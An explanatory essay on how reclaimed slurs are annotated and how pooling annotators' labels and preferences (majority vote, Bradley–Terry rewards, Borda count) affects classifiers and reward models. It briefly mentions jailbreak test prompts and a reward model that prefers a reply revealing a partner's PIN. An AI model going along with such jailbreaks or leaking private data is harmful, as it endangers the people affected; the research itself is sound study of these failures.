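The annotators may still have understood the texts in the same way. Suppose three of the six want every outsider's use of the n-word reported, while the other three think software should never report anyone automatically. Only six of the 15 possible pairs would then agree on any text, and alpha would be about −0.2. Yet each annotator would be applying a consistent rule, and all six might agree about what each author meant. When annotators are asked whether a model should report a text, their answers reflect both a judgement about language and an opinion about moderation.

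### What the annotators said about their answers

Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of the annotators, whose accounts suggest several reasons for the disagreement. One trans interviewee, who had labelled texts containing the f-word, saw it as a word that cisgender gay men had reclaimed, and so did not reclaim it themselves. The researchers counted this interviewee as in-group because they belonged to the LGBTQIA+ community, but by their own account the word was out-group language. "LGBTQIA+" is therefore too broad a category for recruiting f-word annotators.

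Other interviewees described differences between countries and generations. One grew up in Nigeria, where people around them used other slurs more than the n-word. Another said that in several countries outside the United States, people use the b-word more explicitly to attack women. Both people interviewed about the b-word first heard it mainly as an insult and encountered reclaimed uses later, at college and online. They thought older speakers mostly use it as an insult and younger ones are more likely to reclaim it.

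Even an in-group use can express another kind of contempt. One interviewee pointed out that a Black speaker can use the n-word to look down on another because of class. A Black annotator alert to class may hear this in a post that another Black annotator takes as friendly.

The sample was small. The researchers chose people who already knew about AI and content moderation, so the participants were probably more educated and more sceptical of automated moderation than most social media users. Some spoke English as a second language. Chance and colleagues say they did not aim for a representative sample, and they don't claim that the findings generalise. The results show that people who share an identity can disagree widely, but not what proportion of Black or queer people hold each view.

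### The comparison with Perspective API

The low agreement also affects how to read the gaps between Perspective API's scores and annotators' answers. For the n-word, the gap averaged 0.42 for supposed in-group authors and 0.14 for out-group ones. The 0.42 is good evidence of a problem, because annotators wanted only 24% of in-group authors' texts reported, while every text scored well above 0.24. One of the largest gaps was for a text that just expressed surprise that someone had "doubled down".

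The small average gap of 0.14 doesn't show that Perspective API can identify which of an outsider's texts Black annotators would want reported. When annotators disagree about nearly every text, the share who want a given text reported is usually close to the overall average of 54%. With six annotators and an alpha of −0.06, a program that scored every text 0.54 would also have an average gap of roughly 0.14.

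### Why agreement looked higher in QueerReclaimLex

Dorn and colleagues reported kappas of 0.80 and 0.60 for QueerReclaimLex, far above any alpha in *IYKYK*, but the two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | QueerReclaimLex | *IYKYK* |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Eight LGBTQ+ slurs | f-word, b-word and n-word |
| Texts | 109 tweets, each with eight slurs substituted | 300 separate texts |
| Question | Is the post harmful, under a definition with eleven criteria? | Should a model report it as hate speech? (no definition) |
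| Possible answers | Three | Two |
| Annotators per text | Two | Six to nine |
| Posts removed for disagreement | 88 | None reported |
| Statistic | Kappa, possibly weighted | Alpha |

The definition alone could account for a large difference, as detailed rules did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. It also seems to have led annotators to distinguish more sharply between in-group and out-group authors. Changing the supposed author from in-group to out-group raised the share of "harmful" labels by 67 percentage points in QueerReclaimLex. In *IYKYK*, where annotators had no such rule, the same change raised the share of texts they wanted reported by only 24 points, from 32% to 56%.

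Removing 88 of the original 872 posts may also have raised agreement. If Dorn and colleagues calculated agreement after the removal, and if all 88 disagreements were about the in-group author, raw agreement before it was about 75%, compared with the published 83%.

The statistics exaggerate the contrast further. Raw agreement is easier to compare, and for *IYKYK* it can be estimated from alpha and the share of "yes" answers, p:

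raw agreement ≈ 1 − (1 − alpha) × 2p(1 − p)

| | Author in-group | Author out-group |
|---|---|---|
| QueerReclaimLex | 83% | 69.5% |
| *IYKYK*, f-word | 66% | 63% |
| *IYKYK*, b-word | 61% | 63% |
| *IYKYK*, n-word | 70% | 47% |

Except for the n-word with an out-group author, these figures are much closer together than the kappas and alphas suggest. The published kappa of 0.60 for out-group authors, like the 0.80, is too high to have come from the unweighted formula. If annotators chose "harmful" about 82% of the time, 69.5% agreement would give an unweighted kappa close to zero.

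The particular slur probably matters as well. Chance and colleagues' model of the n-word answers suggests that annotators were especially likely to change their reporting decision depending on the supposed author when the text quoted the word. Dorn and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, were less likely to find an outsider's post harmful when it quoted an LGBTQ+ slur. This difference fits the stricter taboo on the n-word, but the n-word estimate is based on only six people's answers. The f-word is the only slur that both studies used, and neither gives figures that would allow a direct comparison of agreement about it.

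To separate these explanations, a study would have to keep the texts, the possible answers and the number of annotators per text the same, and calculate the same agreement statistic before removing any data. It could then give half of the annotators a definition and ask the other half for their own view. If agreement were high only among annotators given the definition, the definition would be responsible. Repeating the task with original tweets and with substituted slurs would show the effect of the templates.

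Such a study would also need out-group annotators. Neither Dorn and colleagues nor Chance and colleagues recruited any, so neither study shows whether members of a group agree more about these texts than outsiders do. An alpha of 0.17 among queer annotators, for example, would suggest that shared identity predicts some agreement if straight annotators reached only 0.05.

### What in-group recruitment buys

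Annotators recruited from the group are more likely to recognise a lyric, a joke or a hostile cliché, and recruiting them gives a say to people affected by the results. But it doesn't reveal who wrote a post or ensure that annotators will agree, and a few recruits can't speak for a whole community.

A designer can improve on a question like "Are you LGBTQIA+?" by asking about the specific word being labeled. Chance and colleagues' screening form asked applicants whether they considered a slur reclaimed, whether they used it and whether outsiders should be able to use it. These answers are probably more relevant than a broad identity to how someone labels the word. For the f-slur, a designer could use them to recruit gay men who greet friends with it, gay men who never say it, and trans people who think it isn't theirs to use.

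Well-informed outsiders may sometimes be able to estimate a group's answers. Pandita and colleagues asked political independents to predict what Democrats would find offensive. The predictions matched Democrats' answers about as well as Democrats matched one another, with an agreement of 0.18 in both cases. This was possible partly because Democrats agreed so little with one another. The researchers could check the predictions only because they had also asked Democrats. A straight annotator's guess about how lesbians would read the third-floor post likewise needs to be checked against lesbians' answers.

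## Combining answers into one label or one reward

A team that has chosen its annotators well still has to decide what to do when they disagree, because most training methods expect one label per post or one preferred reply per comparison. The team can choose how to combine several labels into one, but the usual way of training a reward model on preferences amounts to a voting rule, even if the team didn't intend to use one.

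### Majority, average and distribution

Suppose six annotators rate two posts for harm, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), and know that a lesbian wrote both.

| Post | Ratings | Most common | Average | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There's a new queer on the third floor" | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | 1 | 2.33 | Two thirds chose 1, a third chose 5 |
| A clumsy joke about bisexual people | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 2.33 | Two thirds chose 2, a third chose 3 |

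A majority vote removes every trace of the two people who object strongly to "queer". The average keeps a trace, but makes their objection look the same as mild doubt about a joke. Only the distribution shows that the annotators were sharply divided about one post and not the other. (With yes/no labels, the average and the distribution are the same thing, because the share of "yes" answers also gives the share of "no" answers.)

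Even the distribution doesn't show who objected. If the two annotators who chose 5 are the only ones over 60, that may be the most useful fact about the ratings, and all three methods lose it.

Majority voting almost always loses the view of a small group that consistently reads a word differently. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80% from one group and 20% from another, with five labels for each item. The more often the groups disagreed, the worse majority voting recovered the smaller group's view, while it stayed accurate for the larger one. Four methods that estimate annotators' reliability had the same problem because they treat disagreement with the consensus as error. Most of the loss is due to the group sizes. If each label comes from a randomly chosen annotator, the smaller group supplies three or more of the five labels only 6% of the time.

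### Majority voting in HateXplain

HateXplain is a set of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the effect of combining these labels by majority vote. Annotators disagreed about 48.7% of the training posts. For 42.6% of the 950 test posts they disagreed about, they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

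That is a modest concentration, since an even split would give each of the three pairs of labels about a third of the disagreements. Annotators also disagreed more often about posts whose majority label was "offensive" (67.9%) than about those labeled "hateful" (50.5%) or "normal" (35.5%). This is partly because "offensive" is the middle category, so stricter annotators can choose "hateful" instead and more lenient ones can choose "normal".

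The words that HateXplain's annotators highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence that they had different thresholds and weren't just careless. When two of them disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, they usually highlighted mostly the same words, and sometimes exactly the same ones.

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three versions of the language model BERT. The first learned from majority labels and the second from the distribution of labels, often called soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and the researchers averaged these outputs to get a prediction.

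| Trained on | Accuracy, annotators agreed | Accuracy, annotators disagreed | Confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80% | 58% | 0.71 |
| Distribution | 80% | 58% | 0.65 |
| Each annotator's labels | 83% | 55% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the annotation and that changing the training can't fix it. The accuracy figures don't fully support this, because they count a prediction as correct only if it matches the majority label. A model that learned the minority's view perfectly would be marked wrong whenever it expressed that view. Averaging 106 outputs also pools the annotators again at the last step.

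The majority label is unreliable when opinion is divided. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a post hateful, at least two of three randomly chosen annotators will call it not hateful 35% of the time. No model could predict these reversals from the text, so some of the drop from 80% to 58% was unavoidable.

More worryingly, the model trained on majority labels was fairly confident even when it was wrong about posts that divided annotators, presumably because its training data didn't distinguish a 2–1 vote from a 3–0 vote. Its confidence scores would give little warning to someone deciding which posts to send to a human reviewer. The study didn't test reclaimed slurs separately, and it can't show whose views the majority vote removed because HateXplain has no information about its annotators' backgrounds.

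In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) used a fairer test, measuring how close a model's score is to the share of annotators who chose a label. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic was sexist, and they split 2–1 on about a third. Training on the distribution of annotators' labels moved models' scores closer to those shares on the divisive comments in seven of eight comparisons, but further away on the unanimous ones in six. The models had mostly learned to give less extreme scores, and none could reliably predict which comments would divide people.

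A score of 0.33 for the lesbian's post could therefore mean that a third of readers would object, or that the model tends to avoid scores near 0 or 1. Soft labels also don't restore missing information about the speaker.

### From comparisons to rewards

Preference data contain choices between replies instead of labels. To turn the choices into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from the 1950s. It gives each reply a reward, r, and assumes that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

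chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal rewards give each reply a 50% chance. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, and there are no other replies, the best-fitting gap is:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A reply that wins 90% of the time is therefore 2.20 ahead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard model assumes all annotators share the same underlying preferences. The model treats disagreement between them as random noise around one true ranking.

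The difference is often systematic. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when choices depend on hidden context, which is information the reward model never receives, such as who the annotator is or which question the annotator had in mind. In one experiment, they trained a reward model on choices made half by asking which reply was more helpful and half by asking which was less harmful, without recording which question applied. They then tested it on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness choices and 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness choices.

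Annotators could likewise answer different questions about a reply containing a reclaimed word, with one judging the word and another the writing.

### Why pooled training ranks replies by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this kind of training ranks replies by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each reply wins against the others. In an election where voters rank all the candidates, this gives the same result as awarding a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below them.

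The proof depends on where training stops. If a reply wins more often than the model predicts, raising its reward improves the fit, and if it wins less often, lowering the reward does. At the best fit, neither change helps, so for every reply:

sum of its predicted win rates = sum of its actual win rates

The right-hand side is the Borda count, apart from a constant factor. The reply with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward. Suppose instead that B had a higher Borda count than A, but training gave it a reward no higher than A's. The model would then predict that B does no better than A against any third reply and wins at most half of its comparisons with A, so B's predicted total would be no higher than A's. This is impossible, because B's actual total is higher and the predicted and actual totals have to match.

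Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. They stress that the theorem describes an ideal case, in which data is unlimited and training can set each reply's reward independently. In practice, one model scores every reply, so changing one reward changes others. As a result, the model can rank two replies in the opposite order from the one every annotator chose.

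With only two replies, the one that wins more than half of the comparisons has the higher Borda count. Even this simple case causes problems for reclaimed words.

### When the reward model doesn't know who is asking

Suppose a user asks a language model to tidy up a birthday message in which he affectionately calls a friend the f-word. Reply A keeps the word, and reply B replaces it with "mate". All the annotators are gay men who know how the word is used, and they see whether the user is gay. The training file contains only the message and the replies. With invented but simple numbers, and gay men making up 20% of the users who send such messages, the result is:

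| User | A wins | Reward gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| Gay (20%) | 90% | +2.20 |
| Not gay (80%) | 10% | −2.20 |
| Everyone together | 26% | −1.05 |

The 26% is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%. The annotators were consistent and well informed, yet the reward model scores replacing the slur higher for everybody, including the gay users for whom annotators chose to keep it 90% of the time. If 60% of the users were gay, A would win 58% of the time, and the reward model would score keeping the slur higher for everybody, including straight users. More annotators of the same kind wouldn't help in either case, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the average across all users, which is the wrong quantity to measure.

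The next stage of training can make this worse. Developers use the rewards to adjust a language model, and in the ideal case each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly the reward affects the result. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply and β is 1, it keeps the word 26% of the time, the same as the annotators' average. If β is 5, it keeps the word about 0.5% of the time, so a gay user would have to ask roughly 190 times, on average, to get a reply that keeps his own word.

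### When the annotators come from different groups

Recording the user's group seems to solve this problem. Suppose the developers now do so, and train the reward model to score replies to gay users separately. But this time they recruit annotators from the general public, and only 15% of them are gay men. Those annotators still prefer A 90% of the time for a gay user, while the others prefer it 30% of the time. A wins:

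0.15 × 90% + 0.85 × 30% = 39%

The reward gap is −0.45, so the model still favours replacing the word, although the people who use it would nearly always keep it. (A figure of 90% is generous, given how often in-group annotators disagreed in the study by Chance and colleagues.)

In this example, A would win most comparisons if gay men made up more than a third of the annotators. A data set such as *ModelCitizens* (2025), which balances in-group and out-group annotators, would do better. With half the annotators from each group, A would win 60% of comparisons. The reward gap would have the right sign, but it would be only +0.41, compared with +2.20 from gay annotators alone. A small difference in style between the replies could outweigh it.

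Taking a majority vote on each comparison before training would move the result further from the in-group's view. With three randomly chosen annotators per comparison, A wins 34% of the time instead of 39%, and with five it wins 30%. Collecting more answers per comparison, which usually improves data, here strengthens the out-group's standard.

The two examples fit together. Suppose that both groups of annotators choose A 10% of the time when the user isn't gay, and that gay men are still 20% of users. The reward model then treats a gay user's message as follows:

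| | 15% of annotators are gay men | All annotators are gay men |
|---|---|---|
| User's group not recorded | A wins 16% (gap −1.67) | A wins 26% (gap −1.05) |
| User's group recorded | A wins 39% (gap −0.45) | A wins 90% (gap +2.20) |

Only the bottom right cell has the right sign for gay users. Leaving out the user's group mixes different situations, and combining the annotators mixes different standards for judging the same situation. A team that fixed only one of these problems would see A's score improve but would still train a model that replaces the word. The team might then wrongly conclude that the problem it fixed didn't matter much.

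### When a third reply changes the winner

Both examples so far favour whichever reply gets more than half of the choices, but this need not hold with three or more replies. Suppose the user is known to be gay and a third reply, C, refuses to help with a message containing a slur. Most annotators (60%) prefer keeping the word to replacing it, and replacing it to refusing, so they rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40% object to the word and rank them B, C, A.

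| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (keep) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (replace) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (refuse) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both other replies 60–40, but B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to the third reply, a refusal. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards put B about 0.31 above A. The model predicts that A would win 42% of comparisons with B, when it actually wins 60%. This error occurs because the model must fit all three sets of results with a single score for each reply.

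Including C changed the winner even though nobody ranked it first. The result also depends on how often C appears. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda count so that some replies can appear in comparisons more often than others. Under that definition, B overtakes A once refusals make up more than a fifth of the candidate replies. A language model can phrase the same refusal in dozens of ways, and standard reward training is sensitive to such near-duplicates. The decision to keep or replace a reclaimed word could therefore depend partly on how many refusals the developers happened to sample.

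B is a defensible winner because no annotator ranked it last, while 40% ranked A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable replies over those with stronger but narrower support, and critics complain that this rewards blandness. A compromise makes sense for a notice that everyone in the building will read, but less so for a private message between two gay friends, which the people who dislike the word will never see.

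Taking a majority vote on each comparison before training would put A first here, because A would win both of its comparisons. In the earlier example with mostly out-group annotators, the same step made things worse for the in-group. The default can therefore be the majority's view or a compromise that most people would vote against, depending on which replies the developers compare and how they process the answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists two opposite dangers of Borda-like pooling, which can dilute what a large group wants and smooth away what a small group needs. An, Nakshbandi and Du show in *Differential Voting* (2026) that other training losses (the formulas that measure how badly a model fits the data) correspond to other voting rules, so developers don't have to use Borda.

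The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who want to keep the word pretended to prefer a refusal to a replacement, B's Borda count would fall from 70% to 40% and A would win. This would take some coordination, but people who care about a word and know how the system works might try it.

Changing the voting rule can't reveal how strongly people feel. Suppose one person in five wants to keep the word and the rest want to replace it. If that person cares ten times as much as each of the others, keeping the word does more good in total. If that person cares only twice as much, replacing it does more good. The data are identical in both cases, because the response that replaces the word wins 80% of the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the average strength of people's preferences from comparisons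 alone.

### When pooling is reasonable

Keeping groups separate is harder when a group is small, because it provides few answers. In Ivey and colleagues' simulation, an item has on average only one label from the smaller group, and about a third of items have none. Their method, which estimates a separate label for each group, was still less accurate for the smaller one, mainly for lack of data. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that 20 annotators per item are enough for reasonably reliable estimates of how much groups differ. But if gay men make up 15% of a general pool, getting 20 of them from that pool would take about 133 annotators per item.

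Recruiting them directly is cheaper, but Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *From Fallback to Frontline* that this can be slow, costly or impossible for small and overlapping groups. They also show that a handful of answers is weak evidence of what a group thinks. When a language model estimated what share of women would find a comment toxic, its single guess was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. They expect models to do worse for smaller and more specific groups, which include most communities that have reclaimed a slur.

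Whether to pool answers depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose 60% of gay men would keep a word, compared with 50% of all annotators, and the overall figure is known precisely. Using the overall figure for gay men is then off by 10 percentage points. An estimate from fewer than 24 gay men typically has a larger error than that, so the pooled figure is the better guess. If the true figures are 90% and 39%, as in the earlier example, even one gay man's answer is a better guide on average than the pooled figure. Teams could therefore pool answers about ordinary words and pay for separate estimates for the few words where a small survey finds a large difference.

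Sometimes a platform also has to make one decision even though its annotators are divided, because it can't both remove the lesbian's post and leave it up. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, compare this with a court, which issues one binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions. A platform could likewise follow a 4–2 vote and keep a record of who dissented and why. If someone later complained that the lesbian's post was still up, a reviewer would know that two annotators had wanted it removed because they objected to anyone using the word "queer".

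A language model replying privately doesn't face the same limit, because it can keep the word for one user and replace it for another. But somebody still has to decide how much each annotator's answer counts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that combining answers into a single reward already gives them implicit weights. In the example with 15% gay annotators, the weights depended on who happened to be recruited. A developer who thinks gay men should have more say over the f-word can give their answers more weight, but only if the data show which answers are theirs.

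## Preference data that record who speaks and who judges

A developer needs to know who gave each answer and whose words they were judging. In a social media post, those words are the author's. In a chat with a language model, they may be the user's or the model's.

### Three ways a word can come up in a chat

A reclaimed word can have a different speaker depending on what the model is doing:

- The model interprets the user's word. A lesbian writes, "There's a new queer on the third floor. What should I bring round?" The model has to work out that she is pleased.
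- The model drafts text for the user to send. It chooses the words, but her friends will take her to be the speaker.
- The model uses the word in its own voice, as in "There's a queer film night on Thursday that you could both go to."

Theories of reclamation apply to the first two cases much as they apply to posts, because the speaker is a person with a group and an attitude. In the third case, the speaker belongs to no group that a slur names. Suppose a gay user jokingly calls himself the f-word and invites the model to call him that too. Applied to this case, the theories give different answers:

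| Theory | May the model use the word? |
|---|---|
| Hidden "we" (Ritchie) | No, because the model isn't a gay man |
| Group's permission (Valtonen) | No, unless one user can exercise an authority that belongs to the group |
| Speaker's standing (Cepollaro) | Possibly, if he accepts that the model means it warmly |
| Custom (Lo Guercio and Carranza) | It depends on what gay men have come to expect from chatbots |
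| Community of practice (Anderson) | Only if chatting with gay users counts as taking part in what they do |
| Echo (Bianchi) | Only if he can tell that the model rejects homophobia, and he may doubt that it has attitudes at all |

The theories disagree less about "queer", since outsiders already use it. But even friendly in-group language may be unwelcome from a model. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) asked 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang hard questions about short videos, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. A simulated model offered suggestions in standard English for one video and in the participant's own speech style for the other. Both groups relied more on the suggestions in standard English. Speakers of African American English also trusted that version more and preferred it. Speakers of queer slang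 had no significant preference, but felt more social presence from the version in their slang. The study tested speech styles, not slurs, and people might welcome slang more in a casual chat than in a memory test.

A single preference label usually mixes all three cases. Suppose a user asks for a birthday card for "my queer friend". Reply A opens with "Here's a card for your queer friend," and the card reads, "Happy birthday to my favourite queer!" Reply B uses "LGBTQ+ friend" in the introduction and "my favourite person" in the card. An annotator may love the first card but think a chatbot shouldn't call anyone queer. If she picks B for that reason, the reward model learns to give lower scores to both uses of the word.

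Developers can avoid this by comparing replies that differ in only one place. The introduction and the card can each include or omit the word, which makes four versions and six pairs. Four of those pairs differ in only one place, so the annotator's choice shows what they think of the word there. Developers need a separate comparison for interpretation, such as one between a reply that simply helps the user and one that first warns her about offensive language.

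### What reward models do with dialect and identity terms

Reward models can treat users differently because of how they write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, also called African American English. They took 1,843 prompts from an existing benchmark, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, and used rules to change the grammar and spelling of both prompts and replies to match the dialect. A reward model is accurate when it scores the preferred reply higher. All 17 models were less accurate on the converted text, by 1 to 7 percentage points (about 4 on average), and the drop was significant for 12. One model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored a reply containing "1234" higher when the prompt was converted to "What my partner iPhone PIN?".

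Some of the drop may come from awkward conversion, since students who spoke the dialect had rated one set of rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also compared each model's scores for the same text in both forms. All 17 models gave higher scores to mainstream English when the text had been converted. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models gave significantly higher scores to mainstream English, nine gave higher scores to African American Language and two showed no clear difference. This comparison is also flawed, because the researchers had to score these texts without a prompt.

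This evidence concerns dialect, not reclaimed words. It suggests that a reward model can score the same content differently because of its form, which could also affect a user who writes the n-word without its final "r". But the conversion rules changed grammar and spelling, not vocabulary, so the results don't show how that word affects a score. The results also don't show whether the drop came from annotators' preferences or from a lack of African American Language in the training data.

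A study of single words comes closer to the case where the model itself is the speaker. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models systematically gave low scores to references to some groups, including "homosexuals" and "Jews". The smallest model gave "love" about 4.3, "blacks" −9.25 and "negroes" −9.63, the last slightly below its score for "Hitler".

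Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may have had this side effect. That is plausible, because annotators who reject hateful replies also reject replies that mention the targeted groups. But "pathologist" also scored −9.25, so a low score can mean only that a word is a strange answer to the question. The test would be more informative if the words appeared in replies where they made sense.

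### What PRISM and Community Alignment record

Most public preference data can't show whose preferences they contain. Xu and colleagues note that the major data sets either have one annotator per comparison or merge several answers into one. They cite research on two data sets with several answers per comparison, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain mistakes.

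PRISM and Community Alignment do better because they link each choice to a profile of the person who made it. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own messages and rated up to four replies to the first message in each conversation from 1 to 100.

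The user and the judge are therefore the same person in PRISM, and one profile describes both. This suits drafting tasks, because the person who rates a birthday card is the one who would send it. But it makes the effects of speaker and judge impossible to separate. If Black participants gave higher ratings to replies containing the r-less n-word, the reason could be that Black people judge the word differently or that the replies were for Black users. To tell these apart, Black and white annotators would each have to rate replies to both Black and white users.

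PRISM's profile includes age, gender, ethnicity, religion and education, but not sexual orientation, so researchers can identify gay men and lesbians only if they mention their orientation in their free-text answers. Non-binary people make up 2% of the sample, or about 30 participants. They contributed about 180 conversations on all subjects, at roughly six each.

PRISM has a cluster of prompts about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and non-binary people wrote three times their expected share of these prompts. But the prompts are typically about gender reassignment, pay gaps and trans people in sport. In such debates people talk about groups and have little reason to greet a friend with a reclaimed slur.

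Community Alignment, a larger dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators chose the best of four replies. Some conversations opened with a prompt that the researchers had prepared, and others with a message from the annotator. According to Meta's project page, annotators opened about 27% of the conversations in an earlier, smaller release, and a flag in the data marks these conversations.

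Annotators wrote some of the messages themselves, which made them both user and judge. The other messages were prepared prompts with no real user, so for these the data include the judge's group but no speaker's group.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's group | Stored | Stored |
| User's group | Same person as the judge | Same person, or nobody for a prepared prompt |
| Sexual orientation | Not in the profile | Not in the published breakdown |
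| Judges per prompt | One | At least ten for 2,582 prompts |
| Written explanations | One per conversation | For 44% of comparisons |

The prompts with at least ten judges are the most useful for studying disagreement, because everyone saw the same replies, but they are unlikely to contain reclaimed words. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write the prepared prompts and told it to avoid hate speech, politics and civil rights. This was sensible for a general data set, but it excludes many of the subjects where identity terms come up.

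Even a large data set can contain too few examples of a particular word. Community Alignment has 672 American annotators, about 80 of whom are Black. If each of those 80 made the median number of comparisons, 67, they made about 5,400 in total. If one comparison in 1,000 contained the n-word, they would have judged about five that did. From so few examples, a reward model couldn't reliably separate their view of the word from their view of everything else in those replies. The numbers are even smaller for trans and non-binary people, since only about 12 of the 3,603 annotators are listed under a gender other than male or female.

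The replies also have to differ in how they treat the identity term. Zhang and colleagues found that when a language model generated four replies independently, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. When they asked the model to write four replies together, with diverse values, the share rose to 60%. Replies that involve reclaimed words could have the same problem. If all four replies change "queer" to "LGBTQ+", no annotator can show a preference for keeping "queer", so at least one reply should keep the word and at least one should replace it.

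### Methods that use the judge's identity

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022 for tasks such as labelling toxic comments, lets a developer choose whose judgments count. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each annotator would label a text, using the text, the annotator's identity and the annotator's groups.
2. Choose the make-up of a jury, such as nine gay men and three other people.
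3. Draw matching jurors from the pool of annotators, predict their answers and combine them. Repeat the draw many times so that the result doesn't depend on a few individuals.

The same idea works for preferences. In the earlier example about a gay user's message, gay men chose to keep the f-word 90% of the time and other annotators 30%. A developer could deliberately weight the two groups by choosing a jury of nine gay men and three others, which would cast about nine of its 12 votes for keeping the word (9 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3).

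But the jury doesn't identify the speaker. If the data don't show which users are gay, the jury's votes reflect an average over all users, which was 26% for gay annotators in the earlier example. Even a jury of only gay men would then cast only about three of 12 votes for keeping a gay user's word.

Jury learning also needs annotators whose other answers are in the training data, since Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit from modelling new ones.

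A group-conditioned reward model receives the judge's group as an extra input, so the same reply can have one score for gay judges and another for straight ones. When the model is in use there is no judge, so a developer will be tempted to enter the user's group instead. This is reasonable if the judges were rating replies to their own messages, as in PRISM. But if gay annotators were rating replies to mostly straight users, the model would give gay users the replies that gay people recommend for straight ones.

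Other versions differ in how they combine the groups. Xu and colleagues mention MaxMin-RLHF, which optimises for the worst-served group instead of the average. This would protect a small group whether it needs the word or can't stand it.

A personalised reward learns from one person's choices. In the simplest form, a developer adds a user's past choices to the model's instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ten choices, using GPT-4o to simulate people who consistently favoured one kind of value. With PRISM's original replies, models given the choices reflected the favoured value better than models without them 49–56% of the time, where 50% means no effect. With more varied replies, the range was 43% to 86%. Personalisation suits drafting because the user is both the speaker and the judge. But a user may talk to a model for months before using a reclaimed word, and ten choices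 about unrelated topics such as recipes won't show what she thinks of it.

### Simulated judges

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that estimates, without real judges, how a country's population would answer a survey question. A language model first chooses the characteristics relevant to the question. The method then uses public statistics to build groups, such as religious women over 60, and discards implausible combinations. For each group, a language model writes several different perspectives and predicts how someone holding each one would answer. Finally, the method averages the predicted answers within each group and then across groups.

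Wu and colleagues tested the method on 28,763 combinations of a country and a question. With four language models, its estimates were 8.4–26.4% closer to real survey results than those of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that trains a separate model on text from each broad community and averages their answers. With three of the four models, it also beat a method trained on real survey answers, but it did clearly worse than that method with the fourth.

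Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by size, partly because the method made larger errors for the groups with larger weights. This result therefore doesn't show that small communities deserve an equal say.

The method uses the judge's characteristics, but it simulates the judges and leaves out the speaker. It also chooses those characteristics only from age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity, so it can't represent lesbians as a group. A developer could add sexual orientation, but a language model would still generate the perspectives. If that model wrongly predicts that older lesbians hate the word "queer", the data would present its prediction as their opinion.

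### Methods that use neither identity

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the range has an average μ and a spread σ, and the chance that A beats B is:

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ converts a number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. A reply that some judges love and others hate should get a large spread. But with only one pair of replies, a small gap with a small spread fits the data as well as a large gap with a large spread. Distinguishing these two cases requires comparisons with other replies.

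The method also measures disagreement across a whole data set using r², the share of variation in scores that the visible text explains. A low r² suggests that something hidden affected the choices. In the earlier experiment that mixed choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, r² was 0.53, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone. The method detected that something was missing from the mixed data but couldn't identify it. For a reclaimed word, it could likewise show that judges are divided without showing whether the cause is the speaker, the judges' age or the wording of the card.

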